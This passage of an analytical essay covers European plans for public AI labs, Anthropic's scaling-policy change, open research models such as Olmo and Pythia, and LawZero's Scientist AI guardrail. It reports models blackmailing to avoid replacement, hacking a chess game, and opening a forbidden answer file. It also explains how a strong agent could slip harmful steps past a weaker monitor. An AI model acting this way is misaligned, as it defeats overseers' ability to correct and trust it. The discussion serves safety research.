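Many of them take CERN as their model. CERN is the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, which European governments fund together. The head of the German AI Association was already calling for a "European CERN for AI" in 2021, according to The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era*. Several European groups have proposed quite different versions of the idea.

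The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, has proposed the most expensive version, a laboratory that would build Europe's own frontier models. *CERN for AI* argues that the EU "cannot gamble on foreign, profit-driven companies" to make AI trustworthy, and can't rely on regulation alone. *Building CERN for AI* estimates that the laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, with most of the money coming from the EU and participating countries. It would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of partnership under EU law that CFG thinks could be accountable to the public and still work like a start-up. Members would join in tiers, so that the laboratory could admit more countries later without giving all of them sensitive technology. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that the laboratory would probably have needed some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200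 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026, but nobody has funded it on that scale.

CAIRNE, a European confederation of AI research laboratories, cares more about independence. In Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, it attributes CERN's success to features such as an international treaty, exclusively public funding, and a council on which each country has a scientific and a political delegate. According to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*, CAIRNE's chair Holger Hoos and his deputy Morten Irgens want the same for AI and think current EU initiatives fall short. The European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a narrower facility that would give academics computing power and data. Critics told Science|Business that it was too spread out and had no concrete budget.

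The Commission has mostly put its money into computing. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced four large computing centres in February 2025 on what The Decoder calls a "CERN-like model". The plan has since grown to as many as seven "gigafactories" with up to €10 billion of public money. Applications closed on 12 November 2026, and the Commission expects to decide by early 2027, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. These centres will rent or lend computing to companies and universities, and none of them is a laboratory with its own research programme.

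Two public competitions support model training. In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters in all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. The prize is up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for one year, according to the newsletter article *Sovereign Compute*. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is running a €125 million contest to create up to three frontier laboratories "from scratch", according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*. SPRIND plans to name the winners in autumn 2028 and help each raise up to €1 billion, according to its *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*. SPRIND compares itself to a venture capital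 fund, so these laboratories will probably have investors.

On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the closest thing to a public nonprofit laboratory. It will be a nonprofit company owned by a consortium of the participating states, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The French presidency values its first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million of this over five years, in a mix of money, computing time and engineering help. The launch statement did not specify how much cash the laboratory would get.

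The states are also considering 100 million hours a year on graphics processors. That equals about 11,400 processors running day and night, a small fraction of what CFG thought necessary. EFAI plans to study models of the physical world, simulation and new training methods, so it may not try to match the leading chatbots. It seems to be the European Frontier AI initiative that *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described in January as due to launch in late March. If so, it started eight months late and changed "Frontier" in its name to "Future".

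### The racing objection

The main objection to all of these plans is that another frontier developer would speed up the race. It would compete for the same engineers and chips, and each good model it released would push the others to release theirs sooner. OpenAI recognised the danger in its Charter, which warns of a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Anthropic also acknowledged the trade-off, writing in 2023 that it had to make every effort to keep safety research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology.

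The history of OpenAI and Anthropic supports the objection. OpenAI's founders wanted a careful institution to be in the lead when human-level AI arrived. Several of Anthropic's future founders led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, then left to build a more cautious developer. We can't know how the past ten years would have gone without the two organisations, and Google might have reached the same point a little later. Still, both groups of founders feared a race, and their organisations now compete with each other for first place.

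Another part of the objection is that a cautious developer comes under the same pressure as everyone else. The best evidence is Anthropic's 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Earlier versions of the policy set the safeguards required at each level of capability, such as serious help with making biological weapons. If Anthropic's models became more capable before the safeguards were ready, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the promise always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, it could do so whenever a rival was about to pass one of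 the capability levels without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. It separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to delaying highly capable models in two situations. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and its own are not yet as good. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a public list of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

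Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one pauses while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave other reasons. It had expected the thresholds to produce agreement about when AI had become dangerous, but it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed one. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and the highest level of security against theft, which future thresholds might require, was "currently not possible" according to the research institute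 RAND.

Karnofsky says that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down alone, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure, but he wanted to remove the temptation. He also believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by one developer as an opportunity.

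Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic gave up the obligation to pause, but according to the policy's update page, it made clear in version 3.1 that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

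Little of this reasoning depends on having shareholders. If a nonprofit stopped alone, its rivals would still continue, and it would lose access to the newest models for its research. Anthropic's explanation may leave out some commercial motives, though Karnofsky mentions costs to the business. But if the explanation is even partly right, a nonprofit's freedom from investors would make stopping easier but no more useful.

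### How supporters reply

Supporters of a nonprofit laboratory often argue that one more entrant changes little when several already compete. In a simple model, whether this is true depends on the number of competitors. Suppose a developer working alone would need 60 months on average to reach some dangerous capability, with the same chance of success every month. If n such developers work independently, the first succeeds after 60/n months on average. A second developer shortens the average wait from 60 months to 30, but a sixth shortens it only from 12 months to 10. The real effect could be smaller because the newcomer would take staff and chips from the others, or larger if it published methods they could copy.

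The weakness of this reply is that every entrant after the first few can use it, and together those entrants make up the race even though each one changes little.

More developers also make it harder to agree on slowing down. If each of five developers has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all five agree about 33% of the time. A sixth with the same chance lowers this to 26%, while one that was certain to agree would leave it at 33%. So it matters a great deal whether the nonprofit would keep its word, which is why supporters emphasize its legal form and funding.

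CAIRNE's version best addresses the funding problem. A laboratory with stable public funding under a treaty would not need to release a model early to satisfy investors or pay for the next one. But governments have competitive motives too. SPRIND tells applicants that Europe must become "the counterweight next to the US and China", and a laboratory founded for that purpose would find it hard to explain to its ministers why it had stopped when American and Chinese laboratories had not.

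Another reply is that a nonprofit could train frontier models and keep them private, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2022. It could then study the newest dangers without giving competitors a product to beat. This would protect the research argument but undermine the argument about power, because a hospital can't switch to a model that nobody outside the laboratory may use. Releasing the model openly would give the hospital an alternative, but it would also let every other developer study the weights and build on them.

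## The case for training open models behind the frontier

Ai2 and EleutherAI train models for other people to study and build on. These models are useful if outsiders can learn things from them that frontier companies won't let outsiders learn from frontier models.

Nathan Lambert worked on the post-training of Ai2's Olmo language models from 2023 until 2026, when he became one of several leaders to leave. In *Farewell Ai2*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he asked why Olmo had been influential "despite obviously being far from the frontier in performance", even compared with models of its own size. He thinks it is because Ai2's best work is "research infrastructure". When Ai2 publishes a complete training recipe, many researchers can ask precise questions about how training works, more than Ai2 could ever answer by itself.

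Biologists use fruit flies in much the same way. The flies are cheap and many laboratories keep them, so one group can check another's results. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, calls fully open systems "model organisms" for AI safety research, according to Ai2. On this view, a model only has to be strong enough to show the behaviour researchers want to study.

Lambert also argues that open research trains the next generation of scientists and supplies the terms people use to discuss AI. In autumn 2024, his team tried to post-train Meta's Llama 3 base model better than Meta had. The resulting paper, Tülu 3, coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and researchers elsewhere now use it. He accepts that some research needs enormous computing power, but thinks many people could do more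 good outside the companies that have it. He is most excited about adapting medium-sized open models to specific tasks, which the adapted models could do far more cheaply than a frontier model.

Lambert is judging his own work here, and part of his evidence is that many graduate students at a university he visited told him they were building on Olmo. The work outsiders have done with the models is better evidence.

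### What full openness adds to the weights

A researcher studying how a small model learns to calculate drug doses can use Ai2's Olmicro models to trace how that ability developed during training, which the finished weights alone wouldn't show her.

She starts with the checkpoints, most of which Ai2 saved every 1,000 training steps. She asks each one the same dose questions and finds the interval in which the answers improve. She can then use the published data and code to identify the text the model was trained on during that interval.

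To find out which documents mattered, she can use training-data attribution. She calculates the gradient of the correct answer, which is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more likely, and then does the same for each document. A document's influence is roughly the dot product of the two gradients, g(answer) · g(document), usually with a correction for how sensitive the model is to changes in different directions. A positive result means that training on the document also made the answer more likely. Anyone with the weights can calculate a gradient for any text, but without the training data she would not know whether the model was trained on it.

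The influence score is only an estimate, so she tests it. She resumes training twice from a checkpoint saved before the answers improved, which means she doesn't have to repeat the earlier training. One run uses the original data, and the other leaves out the suspect documents. If only the model trained on the original data learns to calculate doses, the documents were probably necessary.

She can then repeat the experiment at another size. The five Olmicro models share one architecture and a three-stage training recipe: pretraining, 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, and another 100 billion to teach the model to handle long documents. A fifth of the layers can access every earlier token. The others keep a fixed-size running summary, which saves memory on long inputs. Ai2 also published shorter experiments with different architectures, so researchers can compare designs under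 matched conditions.

The shared recipe makes the results fairly predictable. On Ai2's tests, the average score rose from 27.4 for the smallest model to 56.5 for the largest, and a trend line through the four smaller models' scores predicted the largest one's score to within 0.3 points. A student could therefore try an idea on the small models before using a week of computing time on the big one.

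But the conditions are not completely equal, because Ai2 trained the larger models on more data. Differences between the finished models therefore reflect both size and data. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing checkpoints trained on the same amount of text.

Full openness also lets researchers check whether a model has seen the test before. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, on false-belief questions, in which a character thinks an object is still where she left it but the reader knows somebody has moved it. The researchers searched the model's training data and confirmed that their questions were not in it. They then followed the model through its training and found that it did better than chance only after training on 12.5% of its pretraining data. If the data had been secret, they could have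 measured the final score but not ruled out that the model had memorised the answers.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also illustrates the difference between open weights and full openness. Its researchers planted known behaviours in models and tested how well interpretability methods could find them. With OLMo 2, they could plant a behaviour during the original post-training. With Google's Gemma, an open-weight model, they had to add another training stage to the finished model, using Ai2's data. This difference matters because they found that how easily a planted behaviour can be detected depends strongly on how it was trained in.

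### Tracing unwanted behaviour to its source

Ai2 lists several outside studies that its open releases made possible, including Goodfire's work on what models learn by accident from preference training. This kind of post-training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Dolci, the preference data behind Olmo 3, contains about 260,000 pairs. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

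Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result about this kind of training. Suppose that before training the model gives answer y to prompt x with probability π₀(y|x), and that r(x, y) is the reward for that answer. After ideal training, the probability is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The reward is a single number, so it mixes together everything that distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. If the preferred answers happen to contain more links, the model gets rewarded for links, whether or not anyone wanted them.

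The researchers tried to predict such effects before training. They ran the pairs through a model and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many recognisable features, such as refusing a request or discussing religion. They predicted that training would strengthen the features that were more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. After training, these predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the features changed. The figure was 58% for behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, which were often rare in the data.

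The most serious finding in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* was that training on Ai2's preference data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. This happened in all four models the team tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The paper traces part of the problem to prompts that disguise a dangerous request as fiction, where the preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses. Before the training, one model refused to explain how a character in a thriller had made his handgun fully automatic, but afterwards it tried to help.

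Ai2 had taken care to correct the preference data for a known tendency to favour long answers, according to its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). But Goodfire found other problems that nobody had thought to check for. Training also made the model invent links on sensitive topics, flatter people who asked nonsensical questions about physics, and become more likely to write stories in which a character passes gas in a pond and kills the fish.

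The repairs worked less well than the diagnosis. For harmful requests, the best method was to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer showed the unwanted feature. This restored many of the refusals and kept much of the gain in general ability. Of four behaviours tied to particular prompts, only the invented links showed a statistically reliable improvement, and only partly. Removing the odd stories from the preference data did not stop the model from writing them, and Bhalla and colleagues found a larger group of similar stories in data from an earlier stage of Ai2's post-training. They could look there only because Ai2 had published that data too.

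Goodfire is building these methods into a product, so it has a reason to make them sound powerful. The study is also weaker evidence for training models than Ai2's account suggests, because most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with Ai2's data. A nonprofit could have made much of this work possible by publishing good post-training data, without ever pretraining a model. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, did tell Ai2 that Olmo was particularly useful because its whole pipeline is reproducible, which let his team change one part and measure the effect against Ai2's official checkpoints.

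### Tracing social reasoning to pretraining

The other study, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), examined which pretraining texts teach a model to reason about people's feelings and intentions. Because it was about pretraining data, it could not have used a company's model, so it used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Its attribution method was the one that the researcher with the dose questions would use.

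Olmo 3's data contains about 1.26 billion documents after deduplication, so the team sampled 5.68 million. Because scores for single documents were too noisy to interpret, the team sorted the documents into 576 categories, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and averaged the scores within each. They did this for two tests of reasoning (social and scientific) and two of factual knowledge (one in the social sciences, the other in science and technology).

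Performance on the social reasoning test depended on different texts than performance on the other three tests. The patterns of influence for those three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86, but with the pattern for social reasoning at only 0.06 to 0.22. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, social reasoning relied unusually heavily on literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads. Perhaps the most surprising result is that social science knowledge did not depend on the same material.

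The researchers then trained the model to forget the most influential documents and compared this with forgetting random documents on the same topics. Forgetting the influential documents lowered the social reasoning score by 1.6 percentage points more. This is good evidence that the texts matter, but the effect is small. On the other tests it was weak, absent or reversed. Matlin and colleagues used about 37,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H200 chips or the equivalent, and training the largest Olmicro model took roughly 21,500 hours on newer chips. Free models and data therefore don't make all of this research cheap.

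### Other open models

In 2022, BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. In 2023, EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of much smaller models designed for experiments. EleutherAI trained them all on the same data in the same order, and *Pythia* (2023) uses them to study gender bias, memorisation, and how the frequency of a term in the data affects what a model knows.

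| Model | Year | Largest version (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Who supplied the computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion, in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages | A French public supercomputer |
| Pythia | 2023 | 12 billion | About 300 billion | Stability AI, a company |
| Marin | 2025 | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | Google |
| Apertus | 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion, in over 1,000 languages | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre |
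| Olmo 3 | 2025 | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | Ai2 |
| Olmicro | 2026 | 2.7 billion | 5.3 trillion | Ai2 |

BLOOM was built to match the size of a leading model, and within a year much smaller models from companies outperformed it. Pythia did not compete on performance, and it stayed in use longer. *Hidden Holes* (2024), for example, covers the topology of language models, including Pythia. Ai2 calls Pythia one of the most widely used suites of its kind, though it can no longer stand in for a modern model. Its largest version does no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, compared with up to 64,000 for Olmicro.

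The newer projects have different purposes. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe their model as "open and compliant", and they left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training. This makes the model useful to public bodies, and Current AI has already built its chatbot on it. Marin, from Stanford University, publishes its experiments while they are still running, including the ones that fail. EleutherAI has moved towards data that it can share without legal doubt. Its Comma model was trained on two trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, and Matlin and colleagues used the model to check their results.

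BLOOM and Pythia fit Lambert's argument, though two cases can't prove that research models always outlast attempts to compete. A model that competes on performance loses its purpose when a better one appears, whereas Pythia remained useful as long as researchers could learn from it.

### Whether the findings apply to larger models

Studying a model with 2.7 billion parameters may reveal little about models at the frontier. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the worst dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, in which case researchers won't find them by studying a small model such as Olmicro.

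The evidence is mixed. Ai2's trend line predicted an average test score for a model twice the size of the next largest, which is very different from predicting whether a frontier model will deceive its testers. Matlin and colleagues checked their findings on two other open models, Comma and DCLM. Forgetting the influential texts again did selective damage, but the map of which texts mattered differed for each model. A company could therefore use their method on its own data, but could not assume that Olmo's map applies to its model.

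Goodfire's result on harmful requests generalized better, since it appeared in models from two families and across a tenfold range of size. This suggests the fault was mainly in the data. But a model with 70 billion parameters is still far from the frontier.

Some problems seen in frontier models also appear in models small enough for a university to afford. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a later Goodfire experiment in which researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open the file. After ordinary training, the models opened it almost every time. Goodfire reduced the cheating by penalising the internal signals associated with it, but had tested this only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel, one of the researchers, expects the signals to be clearer in larger models, but nobody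 has yet shown this for frontier models.

The best reply comes from Google DeepMind's investigation of Gemini, described in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026). One version of the model confused dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, and filtering bad examples out of its training data did not reliably help. To find out why, the researchers compared Gemini's post-training with Olmo's. They concluded that Gemini had largely picked up both behaviours from the "teacher" model that wrote its example answers. For some small sets of prompts, using answers from a different teacher removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not.

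Olmo was useful here because its post-training was public and different from Gemini's, and it didn't need to be as capable as Gemini. But the researchers also needed access to Gemini. Open models may therefore do the most for frontier safety when people at frontier companies use them too, which a nonprofit can encourage but can't require.

### The widening gap in post-training

Lambert raises a problem with his own case. In his Interconnects essay, he writes that published post-training recipes are about as far behind the companies' methods as they have ever been, and that the gap is growing. Companies keep finding new methods, including ways to train agents to carry out long tasks. He would like to fix this but isn't sure he will manage it this year.

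Part of this lag goes back at least to Ai2's *OLMo 2*. The paper presents the family's largest version as the first fully open model to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic tests, neither of which was OpenAI's best model by then. Post-training has also become harder. In Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, Lambert recalls that most of the work on reinforcement learning went into building systems that could run stable experiments when a large model writes very long answers.

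If open recipes fall too far behind, researchers will get precise answers about methods that no leading company still uses. But Bhalla and colleagues observe that the core process has changed little over the years. Developers still define a reward and train the model to maximise it without moving too far from where it started. What researchers learn about accidental rewards from one dataset should therefore still apply after that dataset is out of date.

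I expect this to hold less well for agents. A preference dataset records pairs of finished answers, whereas an agent takes many steps, uses tools and learns from whether it completed the task. The cheating in Goodfire's puzzle experiment came from training on task completion. This is probably the kind of training for which outside researchers most need an up-to-date open recipe and are least likely to have one.

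### The risk of misuse

Once a nonprofit publishes a model's weights, users can run the model themselves and switch off any guardrail. The nonprofit can't watch for dangerous requests, block them or close accounts, as a company can when it runs the model on its own servers. It also can't give the public a more restricted version, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. The blogger thezvi titled a section of *AI #176 Part 2* "Open Weight Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This."

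The model's own refusals offer limited protection. Goodfire found that ordinary preference training could weaken them by accident, so someone trying to remove them could presumably weaken them further. BigScience's licence for BLOOM forbids various harmful uses, which may restrain a law-abiding company but won't stop a criminal. Other developers train on Dolci, so publishing the data can also spread its flaws to their models.

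Defenders of open release can answer that a fully open model adds little to the danger while stronger open-weight models are available. Someone planning a cyberattack would get more help from the best DeepSeek model than from Olmo. This is a reasonable defence of today's releases, but it depends on the nonprofit staying behind. If Lambert closed the gap in post-training, he would weaken this defence.

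Models of a given size also become less harmless over time as better data and methods make them more capable, so a limit based on size alone would soon be out of date. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model scored about as well as chance on MMLU. Ai2 reports that its Olmicro model, with 275 million parameters, scores well above chance on multiple-choice questions, though the two models were not necessarily tested on the same ones.

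Another reply is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering did not harm the models' other abilities, and they still lacked most of this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on text about dangerous biology. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering would not stop a user who already had the right documents.

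This gives a nonprofit a reason to pretrain models itself, since nobody can filter the data of a model that a company has already trained. It also limits how open the nonprofit can be, because publishing the documents it removed would give misusers a collection of the text they need.

Openness also helps developers fix faults. Because Dolci is public, Goodfire could find the examples that weakened refusals, and anyone who trains on the data can now correct for them. A company's private dataset might have the same fault without any outsider knowing. Correcting the data helps only future models, though, and people who have already downloaded the old weights can keep using them.

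A nonprofit could increase the scientific benefits of open models without increasing the risks to the same degree. Most of the experiments described here used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A nonprofit could keep publishing everything about such models while testing larger ones for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to release them. It would have to set the limit for release in advance and be willing to withhold a model's weights even if researchers were waiting for them.

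## The case for training a different kind of model as a guardrail

LawZero wants to build a safety tool that is itself an advanced model, so it doesn't fit the choice between building tools and training models. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is a Turing Award winner and the most-cited researcher in AI. When it launched in June 2025, it reported a team of more than 15 researchers and said that being a nonprofit would insulate it from "market and government pressures" (LawZero, 2025). Canada and Germany have since committed up to C$300 million to it, which may make it harder to stay insulated from governments.

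Bengio thinks the usual way of training AI can give a model goals that nobody chose. Pretraining teaches it to imitate human writing, including writing by people who lie or protect themselves. Post-training then rewards it for answers that people approve of, which may teach it to flatter or manipulate them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* gives two examples. In a test, Claude 4 could choose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and a model that was losing at chess hacked the computer.

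A guard model trained in the usual way might have the same faults as the agent it guards. Bengio would rather train a model the way we train psychologists, who can study sociopaths without behaving like them.

### Whether a monitor must match the agent

Bengio says a guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. If he is right, LawZero has to match the capabilities of frontier models, and its costs will rise with those of the companies that train them. If a weaker monitor is good enough, a nonprofit could build one for much less.

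Judging an action is often easier than planning it. An AI agent that shortens a clinic's waiting list has to work with calendars, staff rotas and patients' messages, while its monitor may only need to notice that the new schedule drops a patient's cancer scan. The monitor can also read everything the agent has done so far, take longer over each decision, and block an action whenever it is unsure. To carry out a harmful plan, the agent has to get every step past the monitor. If a plan takes ten steps and a weak monitor has an independent 20% chance of catching each one, the whole plan gets through about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

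But the chances aren't independent if the agent is trying to hide something. A strong agent could work out which steps the monitor misses and use only those, so its plan would nearly always get through. It might write a program whose security hole looks like an ordinary bug, or divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Running the same monitor again would not help much, because it would probably miss the same things.

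A weaker monitor could make up for some of this by blocking whatever it does not understand, but it would also block a lot of useful work, and more of it as the agent got further ahead.

Bengio's premise seems too strong as a general rule. A weaker monitor can catch many careless mistakes and crude attempts at misuse. To catch deliberate concealment, a monitor probably has to be close to the agent's level in the area where the agent could hide something, such as code, but it doesn't have to be as good at planning or writing. That is still difficult for a nonprofit to achieve, because frontier agents are very good at code.

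### How Scientist AI would work

The central part of LawZero's design, Scientist AI, is the Predictor, a model that estimates the probability that a given statement is true. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05. An ordinary language model instead calculates the probability of each possible next token.

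The first difference is in the training data. Suppose it includes a forum post claiming that ibuprofen is safe with blood thinners. An ordinary model learns to produce posts like it. LawZero would record that a particular user wrote this on a particular date. The claim's truth is a separate unknown that the Predictor has to estimate from the rest of the data. LawZero would record only direct measurements, the results of running code, and proven statements as facts.

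Bengio and his colleagues assume this will favour learning about the world over imitating people. One fact about how two drugs interact can explain thousands of posts, papers and patient records, so it is a simpler explanation than a separate account of why each person wrote what they did. The paper specifies what sorting the data must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. Sorting a large part of the web correctly would be a big engineering project.

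The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining prior beliefs with the evidence:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, Dₙ is the sorted dataset, and P₀ is a prior that favours simpler explanations. The training loss is zero only when the Predictor agrees with Pₙ on every question, which is what the team means by "honest". An honest answer can be wrong if the data are poor, but it does not depend on its consequences.

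For harder questions, a second trained component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof. The Predictor rates them, and the system averages over several explanations. People can read the explanations, which should make hidden reasoning easier to find, but Bengio and colleagues concede that the model could hold beliefs it never puts into words.

The second difference is that training never rewards the consequences of an answer. LawZero uses the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, and then loses the match on purpose. His forecast is accurate only because he could affect the result. To avoid creating this incentive, LawZero would train the Predictor on a fixed dataset and never favour one version because of what its answers led to after release. The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its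 own answers, and those effects could go into the dataset for a later model as ordinary observations.

This rule could be awkward for an organisation with customers. If hospitals complained that the guardrail blocked too much, LawZero could change the threshold or add the complaints to the next dataset, but it could not keep whichever version of the Predictor had produced the fewest complaints.

The mathematical version of the rule is called consequence-invariance. If future events can be swapped without changing the past or the prior probabilities, training must treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. The paper gives the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, with odds that depend on the published forecast. A forecaster who wanted the number to settle at 5 would push it up from below and down from above. A Predictor with the required symmetry can't do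 this, because its push at any position has to mirror its push at the opposite position. It could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry doesn't rule out all steering. The requirement also applies to the training process, and an imperfect Predictor can still break the symmetry through errors.

### How it would block an action

Separate code, called the Scaffold, controls what the system outputs. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would make at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. The Scaffold then checks the probability that giving the user this estimate would cause one of the harms on the designers' list. That probability is 30%, so the Scaffold returns no prediction.

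The same check could apply to another AI system's actions. Suppose the clinic's agent proposes to cancel every appointment that patients have not confirmed, and the designers have listed "a patient misses urgent treatment this week" as a harm. The Predictor estimates a 1% chance of this if the agent does nothing and 15% if it cancels the appointments. The paper's rule compares the two in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

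logit(0.15) − logit(0.01) = −1.73 + 4.60 ≈ 2.9

With a threshold of 1, the Scaffold blocks the cancellations. If the agent then proposes to send reminders, and the estimated chance of harm is 1.1%, the difference is about 0.1, which is below the threshold, so the reminders go out.

Log-odds measure relative changes, so a threshold of 1 would block an action that raised the chance of harm from one in a million to three in a million (unless the designers chose to ignore such small probabilities), but allow one that raised it from 30% to 50%. Designers would need a lower threshold where the risk is already high, or a separate limit on the absolute probability. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which is wrong for a patient who reports chest pain. The clinic would need a safe default, such as telling her to call an ambulance.

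### The safety theorem

The guardrail depends on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor with a hidden goal could approve actions that served that goal. The paper's main result is a limit on the chance that training produces such a Predictor.

The team calls a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even after passing through its own guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm above a set limit, compared with a system that never answered. They then sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. At every step of training,

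probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines once one grants that C has a limit. What matters is whether C and R are really small.

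Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small using a hypothetical Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to approve a bad reply 100 times for each user, a total of 10,000 errors in the same direction. If each error independently had a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The team stresses that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the number is so small almost entirely because the calculation treats the errors as independent. All 10,000 errors could come from one mistaken belief, for example that patients who stop seeing their friends are becoming more self-reliant. If one Predictor in a thousand had that belief, R could be close to one in a thousand. The team accepts in the paper's appendix that dangerous Predictors could be much less rare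 if the harmful errors lay in directions that the training loss hardly penalises. Its partial remedy is to guarantee safety questions a share of the training, so that such errors raise the loss.

C is plausibly small, because training never rewards harmful consequences and so could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. But nobody can calculate C or R for a real system. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors with similar losses, which would show that R is too large if they found many, but couldn't prove that R is small if they found none.

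The result also requires a neutral prior and a dataset that nobody chose in order to cause a particular outcome. It is useful only if the ideal posterior, behind the same guardrail, would be safe over a whole series of answers. The team has to assume this because many small risks that each pass the threshold could add up to a large one.

LawZero (2026) says the work shows "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That claim is broader than the theorem, which concerns only whether the Predictor itself develops hidden goals. The theorem does not cover misuse, ordinary mistakes, several Predictors interacting, or larger agents built around one.

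Excluding honest mistakes matters most for LawZero's plan, because a Predictor could be perfectly honest and still fail to understand what a stronger agent was doing. The paper argues that with enough training, the Predictor will rarely be confident when the evidence does not justify it. But this applies to the questions it normally receives, and the paper accepts that it may be overconfident on unusual ones. A hostile agent would have a reason to look for those questions, so the monitor needs to be capable as well as honest.

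### From open models to a new one

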